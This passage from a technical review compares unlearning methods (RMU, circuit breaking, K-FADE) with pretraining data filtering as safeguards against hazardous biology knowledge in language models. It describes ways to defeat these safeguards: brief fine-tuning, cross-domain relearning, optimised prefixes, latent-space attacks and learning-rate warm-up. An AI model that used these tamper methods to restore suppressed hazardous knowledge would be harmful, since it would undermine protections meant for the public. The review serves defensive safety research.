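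Eight K-FADE steps, four for biology and four for cybersecurity, reduced Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Bio score from 64.3% to 30.1%. RMU and ELM achieved about the same reduction, but K-FADE changed the model's replies to everyday instructions a little over half as much as RMU did. McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned all three unlearned models for 200 steps of eight passages each (1,600 in total), which restored nearly all the biology performance. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text alone returned the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. K-FADE was more resistant to Wikipedia text, but not to biology papers, even harmless ones. McKinney and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested, including their own, withstands fine-tuning, and that K-FADE is not an effective defence for open-weight models.

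Dang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on hazardous text about one subject can restore a model's suppressed knowledge of another. They made Zephyr-7B unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, using a method related to RMU that uses a random vector, and then fine-tuned it on only five passages from one of the two forget sets.

| Test | Original model | After unlearning | After 5 biology passages | After 5 cybersecurity passages |
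|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.9% | 26.8% | 59.0% | 58.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 43.3% | 25.3% | 33.6% | 42.3% |

Cybersecurity text restored the model's biology knowledge almost as well as biology text did. The passages came from GitHub, a site for sharing software, and totaled at most about 5,000 tokens, so they can't have taught the model virology. Most likely, unlearning had blocked both subjects through the same few layers, and training on either one removed the block. Biology text was less effective at restoring cybersecurity knowledge, recovering a little under half of the lost score. If a developer unlearns several subjects together, an attacker may therefore not need material on each one to recover them.

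Dang and colleagues also replaced the random vector with directions that represent a concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment, and some of these versions resisted the attack. After fine-tuning on five biology passages, the truthfulness version scored only 25.3% on biology, but its MMLU score had dropped from 54.9% to 47.4%, so the fine-tuning had probably damaged the model instead of restoring its knowledge. Removing the unlearning directions from its activations raised the biology score to 62.8%, which shows that the model still had the knowledge, even though fine-tuning on five passages hadn't recovered it.

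The studies disagree about whether fine-tuning on unrelated text restores unlearned knowledge. Wikipedia articles did not restore it in Dang and colleagues' models, but they did in McKinney and colleagues' tests of models unlearned with RMU or ELM. The two groups used different unlearning methods, and Dang and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA while McKinney and colleagues trained all parameters. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. The disagreement matters in practice because a safeguard that fails only after fine-tuning on related text is much less likely to fail by accident.

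In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to mid-2026, concentrating on methods that use gradients to change the weights, which are the most common. They distinguish between suppressing a behaviour, weakening the internal representations behind it, and true forgetting, which would leave a model equivalent to one retrained without the data. They consider true forgetting the minimum needed to protect hazardous knowledge from a determined attacker, but none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves it. Several groups, including Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, are now designing methods specifically to resist relearning.

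### What suppression is still good for

Developers of these methods can reply that fine-tuning is the wrong test for a model whose weights stay private. Most users of such a model can only send it prompts, and the safeguards resist prompt attacks much better than tampering. In Che and colleagues' tests, the best prompt attack on circuit breaking raised the score by two points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. For RMU, the increases were eight and 31 points.

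Prompt attacks can be more effective than those figures suggest. Łucki and colleagues found a prefix that raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 53.9% when placed before the questions. Unlearning offered no clear advantage here, because the same kind of attack raised the refusal-trained model's score to 49.0%. However, finding the prefix required access to the models' internals, which customers of a closed service don't have. The RMU model also often gave wrong and overconfident answers in conversations with such a prefix, so a high multiple-choice score did not mean it had become a useful adviser.

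Attackers without access to the weights may have better methods than the published ones. Che and colleagues had the UK AI Security Institute try its confidential prompt attacks on 65 unlearned models. Fine-tuning matched or beat these attacks on 60 of the models, and matched or beat the five public prompt attacks on 64. The gap between prompting and fine-tuning may therefore narrow as prompt attacks improve.

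A company that lets customers fine-tune its model without handing over the weights has another option. McKinney and colleagues suggest saving the change that unlearning made to the weights and adding it again after each round of fine-tuning:

protected weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

This takes almost no compute, since the company has already calculated the difference. It lowered the biology score again even when the fine-tuning had used text from the forget set, and it worked considerably better with K-FADE than with RMU or ELM. The same method would help a developer who wants to keep training its own model without repeating the unlearning. It doesn't protect open-weight models, because a user who has just restored the knowledge would have to choose to suppress it again.

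## How much fine-tuning do filtered language models withstand?

Three studies compared how well filtered models and models with post-training safeguards withstand fine-tuning, and the filtered models held up better in all three. Depending on the study, they withstood from 1.5 times to more than ten times as much fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues used by far the largest models but stopped fine-tuning before the filtered ones had caught up with an unfiltered model. The other two studies used smaller models and continued until the filtered ones caught up.

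### The models in the *Deep Ignorance* study

O'Brien and colleagues compared five versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained three from scratch on 550 billion tokens each: an unfiltered baseline, one with a weak filter and one with a strong filter. They made the other two by applying circuit breaking to the baseline. The three models trained from scratch had the same architecture and training settings, so differences between them should come from the data. Filtering left less text, so the filtered models were trained on a small part of it twice to reach the same total.

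Both filters start from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a Llama model extracted from about 15,000 papers on biothreat-related topics. The strong filter removes every document that contains at least two of these terms. When O'Brien and colleagues tested this rule, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. The list includes terms such as "inactivated vaccines" and "memory B cells", so the filter also removed ordinary immunology documents. The weak filter applies the same rule to the pretraining data. For the annealing data, it adds a small classifier that checks the flagged documents and keeps those with a low hazard score. Even the version of this process that used the most compute added less than 1% to the training compute.

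| Model | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | none | none | 43.2% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 8.4% | 5.0% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 8.4% | 9.4% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

The multiple-choice column covers the 868 WMDP-Bio questions that are hard to guess. Blind guessing scores 25% on both biology tests. General ability is the average score on four tests of knowledge, language and common sense. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it does not show that filtering made the model better overall. On MMLU, the weakly filtered model and the baseline scored within 0.1 points of each other.

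O'Brien and colleagues wanted to compare filtering with the most durable post-training safeguard available, and they chose circuit breaking, citing tests by Che and colleagues. In those tests, however, RMU withstood tampering better than circuit breaking, though it made the model somewhat less fluent, so RMU might have been a stronger baseline. One of the two safeguarded models used circuit breaking alone, and the other combined it with latent adversarial training. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because of its cost and side effects.

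Filtering was clearly the better safeguard only after the fine-tuning attacks. Before them, the circuit-broken models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on multiple choice and slightly higher on the cloze test.

### What 305 million tokens of fine-tuning achieved

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model four times on the WMDP collection of biothreat papers. They published graphs of the average score during fine-tuning but did not list the final scores. They report in their blog post that fine-tuning raised every model's score. The circuit-broken model returned to the baseline's level after only a little fine-tuning, while the filtered models were still noticeably below it at the end.

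No filtered model had reached parity when the researchers stopped fine-tuning at 305 million tokens. That figure is therefore not the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the knowledge, although later papers sometimes treat it that way.

The filtered models failed to match a baseline that had also been fine-tuned. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model on the same papers, and its score rose too. A filtered model could therefore pass the baseline's original cloze-test score of 36.3% and still trail the fine-tuned baseline. Researchers who measure how much fine-tuning it takes to reach parity usually compare against a baseline without extra training, which is easier for the attacker to match. The comparison is also imprecise, because a score on 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points and the filtered models started only about nine points behind.

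The claim that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning needs similar care. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which several hundred steps or fewer were enough to undo post-training safeguards. Their filtered models went through about 9,300 steps, which they round to 10,000, without reaching parity. The claim therefore compares the number of steps that broke one kind of safeguard with the number that failed to break another, so the true ratio for this attack could be much higher than ten.

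The *Deep Ignorance* attack used 80,000 different training examples, which is large by the standards of the field. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies that tried to recover biology knowledge from models of at least a billion parameters, and eight of them used no more than 1,273 different examples. However, the list shows how much fine-tuning each group ran, which was sometimes more than they needed to break the safeguard.

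### Other attacks on the same models

The clearest practical difference between the two approaches is that fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Adding latent adversarial training to circuit breaking did not stop fine-tuning from undoing it.

The filtered models did worse under a latent-space attack, which changes a model's internal activations while it reads a question but leaves its weights alone. O'Brien and colleagues computed one set of changes that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then tested those changes on other questions. The attack worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple choice. The model with both circuit breaking and latent adversarial training resisted it better, which makes sense because latent adversarial training prepares a model for this kind of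 interference. The attack failed on the cloze test, where the filtered models did best. The researchers suspected that the attack taught test-taking tricks, which fits with how little virology a model can learn from 32 questions.

The main attack used the papers from which the exam questions came, and a real attacker may not have such well-matched text. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the baseline and the weakly filtered model on the 80,000 annealing documents that their classifier rated most hazardous. After 150 million tokens, these documents had raised scores less than the same amount of text from the WMDP papers, especially on the cloze test. An attacker who collects similar text from the web would probably make slower progress than the main results suggest. But the 80,000 documents are a tiny sample of what the filter removed, which was about 35 million documents from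 the pretraining data alone, and O'Brien and colleagues expect the difference to shrink for an attacker who has all of that text.

Some evidence also suggests that the main attack could have been stronger. In a side experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology papers to the annealing data of a filtered model, hoping that wrong facts would make the right ones harder to learn. The false papers brought no clear benefit, but while attacking these models, the researchers found that raising the learning rate gradually at the start made fine-tuning more stable and slightly more effective. They mention this technique only for the models trained on false papers. Qi and colleagues had used a slower version of this warm-up to defeat TAR, so it is an obvious technique to try on the other filtered models. Mixing Wikipedia text into the biothreat papers, another common technique,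 did not improve the attack.

Few groups can repeat an experiment of this size. Training one of the models took about 15,600 GPU-hours, roughly 460 times the 34 GPU-hours that O'Brien and colleagues report for their attacks. The compute contract for all the pretraining runs was for $476,000. Researchers who want to compare many filters or model sizes have to work with smaller models.

### Filtering documents and filtering single words

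In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They tried to keep the models from learning medicine without reducing what they learned about related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because models this small learn too little about those subjects to give a useful signal.

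A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page. One page in the data describes a hydroponic farm and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. Keeping the page lets in some medical text, but discarding it also removes the text about farming. Such fragments are a concern because GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from training on English pages that contained only occasional snatches of it.

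Rathi and Radford therefore trained a classifier to label individual tokens as medical or not. They tested two ways of withholding the medical tokens, along with an ordinary document filter.

The first method, loss masking, changes which predictions count during training. In simplified notation, the loss for a passage is:

loss = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gives that token after reading the ones before it. The weight mₜ is 1 for ordinary tokens and 0 for medical ones, and Σ sums the results over the whole passage. In normal pretraining, every mₜ is 1. When mₜ is 0, the model isn't trained to produce that token. But it still reads the medical tokens when it predicts the text after them, so it can learn something about how people use them.

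Token removal, the second method, uses the same formula but also replaces every medical token with a placeholder, so the model neither receives the token as input nor learns to predict it. The disadvantage is that many sentences are then missing words.

Before any attack, token removal seemed much stronger than document filtering. Rathi and Radford measured how much compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal did no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

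They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered baseline did. They did the same with a model that had learned medicine and then gone through RMU. The results for the largest models were as follows.

| Safeguard | Does the model read medical words? | Does it learn to predict them? | Tokens needed for parity, compared with RMU |
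|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Yes | Yes, before unlearning | 1 |
| Document filtering | Only where the filter missed them | Only where the filter missed them | 1.5 times |
| Loss masking | Yes | Only where the classifier missed them | 3 times |
| Token removal | Only where the classifier missed them | Only where the classifier missed them | 13 times |

Only token removal is ten times more robust than unlearning, though the paper's introduction says this of filtering in general. Filters like those of O'Brien and colleagues remove whole documents, and in this test such a filter took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to undo as RMU did.

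A model's performance before an attack is also a poor guide to how long it will withstand one. The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but its loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began. Token removal's advantage over document filtering was more than 200 to 1 when measured in pretraining compute, but less than 9 to 1 when measured in fine-tuning tokens.

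### Does the advantage grow with model size?

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to reach parity, relative to their pretraining compute. This was true of every safeguard, but RMU weakened faster than any form of filtering as models grew. They conclude that the gap between unlearning and filtering will continue to widen with model size.

The ratio between RMU and filtering does grow with model size, even though shares of pretraining compute can mislead in comparisons between sizes. Models of the same size had about the same amount of pretraining, so the ratio is the same whether it is calculated from shares or from tokens. But this result comes from one study, whose largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models whose release worries developers most.

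Glarou and Jaggi built on the same setup with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, and their results partly support this picture. Token removal took 1.26 times as much fine-tuning to overcome as document filtering at the smallest size and 2.16 times as much at the largest. Some of the increase at the largest size may come from the filter itself, since it removed 20% of tokens from that model's data and only 15% from the others'. Even at the largest size, an attacker needed only 0.23 million tokens of fine-tuning to overcome token removal.

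They saw no clear trend with model size for RMU, which they applied to already filtered models. At every size, the combination took between 1.34 and 1.47 times as much fine-tuning to overcome as document filtering alone. This does not conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding, because a filtered model has much less medical knowledge for RMU to suppress.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

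In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to withhold biology. Wikipedia's classification service gave each article a topic. The weak filter removed only articles labelled biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and articles on the earth and the environment, since these often contain some biology.

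Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on an equal mix of biology and non-biology articles. They measured how much biology text each model needed before it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model.

| Safeguard | Steps to parity | Biology tokens to parity | Compared with RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 1 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 6.5 times |
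| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 7 times |

The paper's main subject is selective gradient masking, which confines unwanted knowledge to removable parameters. Overcoming it took as many fine-tuning steps as overcoming the strict filter.

These ratios are less precise than they look. All the step counts are multiples of 25, which suggests the researchers tested the models every 25 steps. If so, RMU could have failed at any point between steps 25 and 50, and the weak filter's advantage could be anywhere from 6 to 13 times.

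Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million. To bring the weakly filtered model up to parity, the attacker had to supply about 62% as much biology text as the filter had removed, so in this test undoing the filter was close to training the model on the text it had missed. The RMU model needed under 10% as much biology text as the filter had removed.

The strict filter removed three more subjects than the weak one but added only 25 steps to the attack, and the model lost a lot of harmless knowledge about those subjects. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter likewise removed almost twice as many annealing documents as their weak one, and neither model reached parity.

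### Why the reported advantage varies so much

| Study | Parameters | Withheld subject | Compared with | Measure of success | Filtering's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biothreat-related biology | Circuit breaking | Exam score after a fixed amount of fine-tuning | More than 10 times |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | RMU | Parity in predicting medical papers | 1.5 times (documents), 3 times (loss masking), 13 times (token removal) |
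| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | RMU | Parity in predicting Wikipedia's biology articles | 6.5 times (weak), 7 times (strict) |

The most puzzling difference is between 1.5 and 6.5, because both figures compare document filtering with RMU and use parity in predicting text. Model size can't explain the difference, because the advantage grew with size in Rathi and Radford's tests, so it should have been below 1.5 at 254 million parameters.

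A likelier explanation is that the researchers measured parity on different kinds of text. Shilov and colleagues tested their models on Wikipedia articles, the kind of text on which the baseline had trained. To match the baseline, a filtered model had to learn much of the missing biology. Rathi and Radford tested theirs on PubMed papers, but their baseline had trained on educational web pages. A filtered model could catch up partly by learning the style of medical papers, without learning all the medicine that the baseline had learned. This makes the filter look easier to undo than it is.

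Glarou and Jaggi needed very little text in the same kind of test, which supports this explanation. Their document filter withheld about four billion tokens from the largest model, and the attacker needed one token for every 40,000 withheld to reach parity. Exam questions are less prone to this problem, so O'Brien and colleagues' result deserves to be taken seriously even though it has no end point.

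The attacker's training mixture may have widened the gap in the Wikipedia study by helping the attacker more against RMU than against the filters. Half of the text that Shilov and colleagues used came from outside biology, and in Chen and colleagues' tests, a mixture of this kind made an attack on RMU far more successful. Rathi and Radford used only medical papers, which may have made RMU look more durable.

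The ratio also depends on which method filtering is compared with. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking, which did worse than RMU under tampering in Che and colleagues' tests. A comparison with RMU might have produced a smaller ratio, though probably still a large one, since fine-tuning usually undoes RMU within a few hundred steps too.

Stricter filtering makes models more resistant to fine-tuning in some cases but not in others. Rathi and Radford got far more resistance by filtering out medical words inside otherwise harmless pages, while Shilov and colleagues got almost none by discarding whole neighbouring subjects. The difference is probably in what each filter leaves behind. A document filter can leave medical sentences in pages on farming or history, and an attacker can build on those. Discarding all of chemistry removes mostly chemistry and only some stray biology.

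How well filtering withstands fine-tuning may also depend on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents, which fits the details of virology better than medicine. Health advice is widespread on the web, so a document filter is likely to miss more of it. None of the three studies changed the subject while keeping the model, filter and attack the same, so the size of this effect is unknown.

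None of them fine-tuned a filtered model with billions of parameters until it matched the baseline on exam questions, either. For the kind of filter that O'Brien and colleagues used, the best available figures are therefore an advantage of 1.5 to 7 times over RMU in small models, and of more than ten times, with no known upper limit, over circuit breaking in a larger model.

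## Is an attacker reviving old knowledge or teaching the model anew?

When a model's score rises after fine-tuning, the attacker may have uncovered latent knowledge, meaning information still in the weights. But the training text may have supplied the missing facts, or the model may only have learned how to answer that kind of test. If fine-tuning merely teaches an unlearned model the subject again, unlearning removed more knowledge than the quick recovery suggests. Researchers use three controls to tell these explanations apart.

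| Control | What the researchers do | What a rising score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out facts | Fine-tune on some facts and test on others that do not follow from them | The tested facts were still in the weights |
| Benign fine-tuning | Fine-tune on text without any relevant facts | The text did not supply the knowledge |
| Never-trained model | Run the same attack on a model that never saw the data | Any extra gain in the unlearned model came from its earlier learning |

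### Learning the test instead of the subject

The measured success of an attack can depend on how researchers score the model's answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned unlearned models and tested them on WMDP-Bio. The models returned to roughly their original score when the researchers took the most probable answer letter, but recovered much less, especially those unlearned with NPO, when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. The scoring method also mattered for the prefix that Łucki and colleagues used against RMU, which raised the score to 53.9% when the researchers counted letters but only to 26.3% when they checked the answers the model wrote out.

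Feng and colleagues also suspect that such a prefix could itself contain the answers. They calculate that 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to encode that many correct letters. However, Łucki and colleagues optimised their prefix on fewer than ten questions, and those could hardly have contained the answers to more than a thousand others.

Filtered models might score poorly only because they have had less practice with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their unfiltered baseline and their weakly filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, about 36 million tokens, from which they had removed advanced biology. On the questions that are hard to guess, the baseline rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed just under ten points, so the filtered model most likely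 did lack the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think the extra practice helped so little because the annealing data already contained 28.6 million documents from Flan, a collection of questions and instructions in many formats.

The deliberately false biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues tried as an extra safeguard often raised the filtered models' biothreat scores. This result is harder to explain, because false facts should not help a model answer correctly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the test. The papers may also have taught some real biology, since the instructions for writing one version were to leave common knowledge unchanged.

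### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a method has truly removed that fact, the unlearned weights should look no different from those of a model that had learned 1949 instead. In symbols:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

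Here Y is the answer to the question, θ is the weights before unlearning, and U(θ) is the weights afterwards. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can calculate how much unlearned knowledge remains in a large language model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They make the model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune it on four fifths of them, and test it on the rest. If the facts are independent, the fine-tuning cannot teach the held-out answers, so any that the model recovers must still have been in its weights.

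They used four datasets, with 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 for testing in each.

| Dataset | Contents | When the model learned the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events of the 20th century | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped so that training and test subjects have little in common | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, without near-duplicates | Pretraining |
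| Random Birthdays | Randomly generated names and birth years | Fine-tuning by the researchers |

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on sentences that state each question's wrong answers as fact. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain domain fell by no more than 5%. Unlearning used ordinary sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions. The attack therefore also taught the test format, so they gave the original model the same fine-tuning and compared the two on the held-out questions:

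recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same attack

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. This rate slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. For example, if the original model scored 70%, blind guessing would give a recovery rate of 36%, and a rate of 88% would mean that the attack had restored about 81% of the accuracy above chance. Even so, most of the knowledge had survived. Stronger unlearning did not help much. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain domain fell to 25%, the attack still restored a high score on the held-out dates.

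For the birthdays, the recovery rate was still high with RMU but below 35% with the other two methods, which is not far from guessing. Deeb and Roger had reported in an earlier version of the paper that the attack recovered the birthdays too. A reviewer's question then led them to discover that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the result changed when they fixed the mistake.

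Fine-tuning may add knowledge only superficially, which would make that knowledge easier to remove. A reader of Roger's forum post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* suggests another explanation, that a model stores random facts in isolation, so training on some doesn't bring back the others. But the exact dates of historical events also seem fairly unrelated, and those came back after unlearning. Whatever the reason, tests that fine-tune a model on invented facts and then unlearn them may overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes knowledge from pretraining.

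Deeb and Roger also checked that their attack can recover knowledge that is certain to still be in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by training only the second half, so the layers that held the birthdays did not change. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and the attack quickly brought it back to 83%.

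A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. Deeb and Roger point out that an unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* avoids this problem by studying two-layer networks whose knowledge researchers can read directly from the weights, but nobody can yet do that with a large language model.

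### When the held-out facts can be inferred

All of this depends on the facts being independent. To check this for the birthdays, Deeb and Roger ran the attack on a model that had never learned any of them. Its best score on the held-out questions was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of that difference is probably luck, because they kept the best result from several learning rates and passes through the data.

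For the other datasets, they had no model that had never been taught the facts, so they removed overlaps between questions by hand or with software. WMDP, for instance, contains two nearly identical questions about the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and training on one would give away the answer to the other. Their similarity filter was deliberately strict and kept only 785 of about 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions.

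Even invented facts can overlap in subtle ways. Feng and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a widely used set of questions about fictitious authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on 100 to 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on held-out questions about other people rose significantly, although it had never seen the answers, evidently because the invented biographies share patterns that help a model guess. In an unlearned model, the same rise would have looked like recovered knowledge.

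Telling revived knowledge from new learning is even harder in real subjects such as virology, where mechanisms connect the facts and a capable model can work out some from others. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test does not suit skills such as programming, because a skill is hard to divide into independent pieces.

A reader of Roger's post took this further by imagining a perfect scalpel that cuts everything about Harry Potter out of a model. The cut might leave a gap shaped so that a little text about Harry Potter would be enough to restore the rest, and the test result would then wrongly suggest hidden knowledge. Roger doubts that this makes the test too strict, since a gap so easy to fill gives little protection against misuse. The objection still matters for the comparison with filtering, because a quick recovery would not prove that the facts had stayed in the weights.

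### Fine-tuning without any relevant facts

Benign fine-tuning avoids the independence problem if the training text is unrelated to the forget domain. The Wikipedia articles that undid circuit breaking meet this condition, because fine-tuning on them did not raise the filtered models' scores.

If fine-tuning on unrelated data doesn't restore the knowledge, that is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Fine-tuning McKinney and colleagues' K-FADE model on Wikipedia text did not restore its knowledge, but fine-tuning it on harmless biology papers did, so the knowledge was still there. Researchers also need to be careful about which data they call unrelated. Łucki and colleagues' retain-set examples were about general biology, and models of biological sequences have regained performance on some viral tasks after training only on non-viral data.

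### Attacking a model that never saw the data

The most direct control is to train a second model without the forget domain and attack it the same way. Shankar and colleagues describe this as the gold standard in older work on unlearning, but retraining a modern language model from scratch usually costs too much.

Training a comparison model from scratch without the data is practical for small image classifiers, so Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used them in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They trained a network to sort pictures into ten classes, then made it unlearn a set of unusual aeroplane pictures. Its accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%, but fine-tuning it on only the remaining pictures brought the accuracy back to nearly 100%. A network trained from scratch without the unusual aeroplanes stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the remaining pictures could not have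 taught the first network to recognise the unusual ones. Many unlearning methods failed in this way, including circuit breaking.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on language models with TOFU. Training on a mixture of forgotten and retained text raised their RMU model's score to 0.76, but it raised the score of a model that had never learned about the forgotten authors only from 0.06 to 0.08. The mixture included text about those authors, but the second model learned very little from it, so nearly all of the RMU model's recovery came from knowledge still in its weights.

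Studies of pretraining data filtering incidentally provide this control, since a filtered model is close to one that never saw the subject. The two aren't identical because every filter misses some text on the subject.

### How much effort does earlier learning save?

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used a comparison of this kind on his own memory in the 1880s. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then learned the same lists again. Relearning took less work than learning them the first time, even when he could no longer recite them. He treated the share of the work he saved as a measure of what he had retained. The equivalent for a language model is:

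saving = 1 − (cost to restore the unlearned model ÷ cost to teach the never-trained model)

A saving of 0 means that earlier learning didn't help the attacker, and a saving close to 1 means that it left the attacker with almost no training to do. Ebbinghaus could compare relearning with his own first attempt. Pretraining mixes all subjects together, so it is hard to tell how much training any one subject originally took, and researchers need a separate model for comparison.

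In the Wikipedia experiment from *Beyond Data Filtering*, the attack needed 13 million tokens of biology text to bring the RMU model to parity and 85 million for the weakly filtered model. The RMU model therefore took about 85% fewer tokens (1 − 13/85). The models were probably tested only every 25 steps, so the true figure could be anywhere from 83% to 92%.

This is good evidence that RMU left a lot of biology in the model, since the filtered model trained on the same 13 million tokens and still fell short of the baseline. But the 85% figure measures effort, so it does not mean that 85% of the facts survived. A model may learn a subject's vocabulary and style from little text and need far more for the details, so the effort does not rise in proportion to the amount of knowledge.

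The saving can also be misleadingly low. Unlearning that damages a model may slow all its later learning, so recovering the facts takes more training even if the model still holds them. A filter that misses much of a subject also lowers the saving, because the comparison model then needs less training to learn that subject. The fine-tuning ratios that Rathi and Radford report for medicine show how much the choice of comparison model matters.

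| Forget domain | Comparison model | Cost to teach it, relative to restoring the RMU model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Weak document filter | 6.5 times | 85% |
| Biology | Strict document filter | 7 times | 86% |
| Medicine | Document filter | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Medicine | Token removal | 13 times | 92% |

Both medicine rows use the same RMU model, so the knowledge it kept can't explain why they differ. They differ because document filtering left more medicine in the training data than token removal did. The token-removal model is probably closer to one that never learned medicine, though the words missing from its training text may also have made it harder for the model to learn from medical papers later.

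### Relearning in early neural networks

Hinton and Plaut reported this effect in a small neural network in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987). They trained the network to link 100 random input patterns to 100 random output patterns, then taught it five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on only some of the old pairs, the pairs they left out at first improved nearly as much as the retrained ones, even when they retrained only ten of the hundred. Because the pairs were random, the network could not have inferred one from another, which makes the experiment a clean version of the test that Deeb and Roger later used.

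Their explanation is that a network spreads each memory over many connections. Retraining on some memories pushes all the weights back towards their old values, and this helps the other memories too. For a simpler network without a middle layer, they calculated that retraining on one pair gives any other pair about a quarter of the improvement it would get from direct training. If the network retrains on 50 pairs, a pair that was left out improves by this fraction of what a retrained pair gains:

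(50 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94

The top line adds up the help from 50 other pairs. The bottom line is a retrained pair's own improvement plus the help from the other 49. The figure applies only to the start of retraining, and the effect weakens as retraining continues. Hinton and Plaut credit Hinton and Sejnowski with first describing the effect in 1986. *Free-Lunch Learning* later proved that the effect necessarily follows when a network stores memories in this distributed way, and that it becomes more likely as the number of connections grows.

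Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, found that even training on an unrelated task can bring back old memories. They repeated the first two stages of Hinton and Plaut's experiment, then trained the network on five new random pairs instead of any old ones. After one pass, performance on the original pairs had improved in 63% of 380 runs, but by the sixth pass it was better in fewer than half. Their explanation is that in a network with many weights, a small move from the damaged state towards almost any new solution tends to bring the weights slightly closer to where they were before the damage. Harvey and Stone counted how often performance improved, not by how much, and the benefit soon faded. An effect this weak probably can't explain by itself why training on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking so thoroughly.

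## Why does knowledge that was never learned take longer to restore?

Knowledge that was never learned most likely takes longer to restore because the attacker has more work to do. A model that has undergone unlearning still holds most of the facts, so fine-tuning only has to remove whatever blocks them. A model trained on filtered data lacks the facts, so the attacker's text must supply them and fine-tuning must store them in the weights. Experiments on small models support both parts of this explanation, but there is little evidence from large models. O'Brien and colleagues write that little research has studied how missing knowledge differs from hidden knowledge inside a network, and they hope others will use their released models to study the difference.

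### A thin change over intact machinery

One explanation is that post-training makes a small change to a model but leaves its underlying mechanisms intact, and further fine-tuning removes that change. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models and artificial tasks where they knew exactly which abilities each model had learned.

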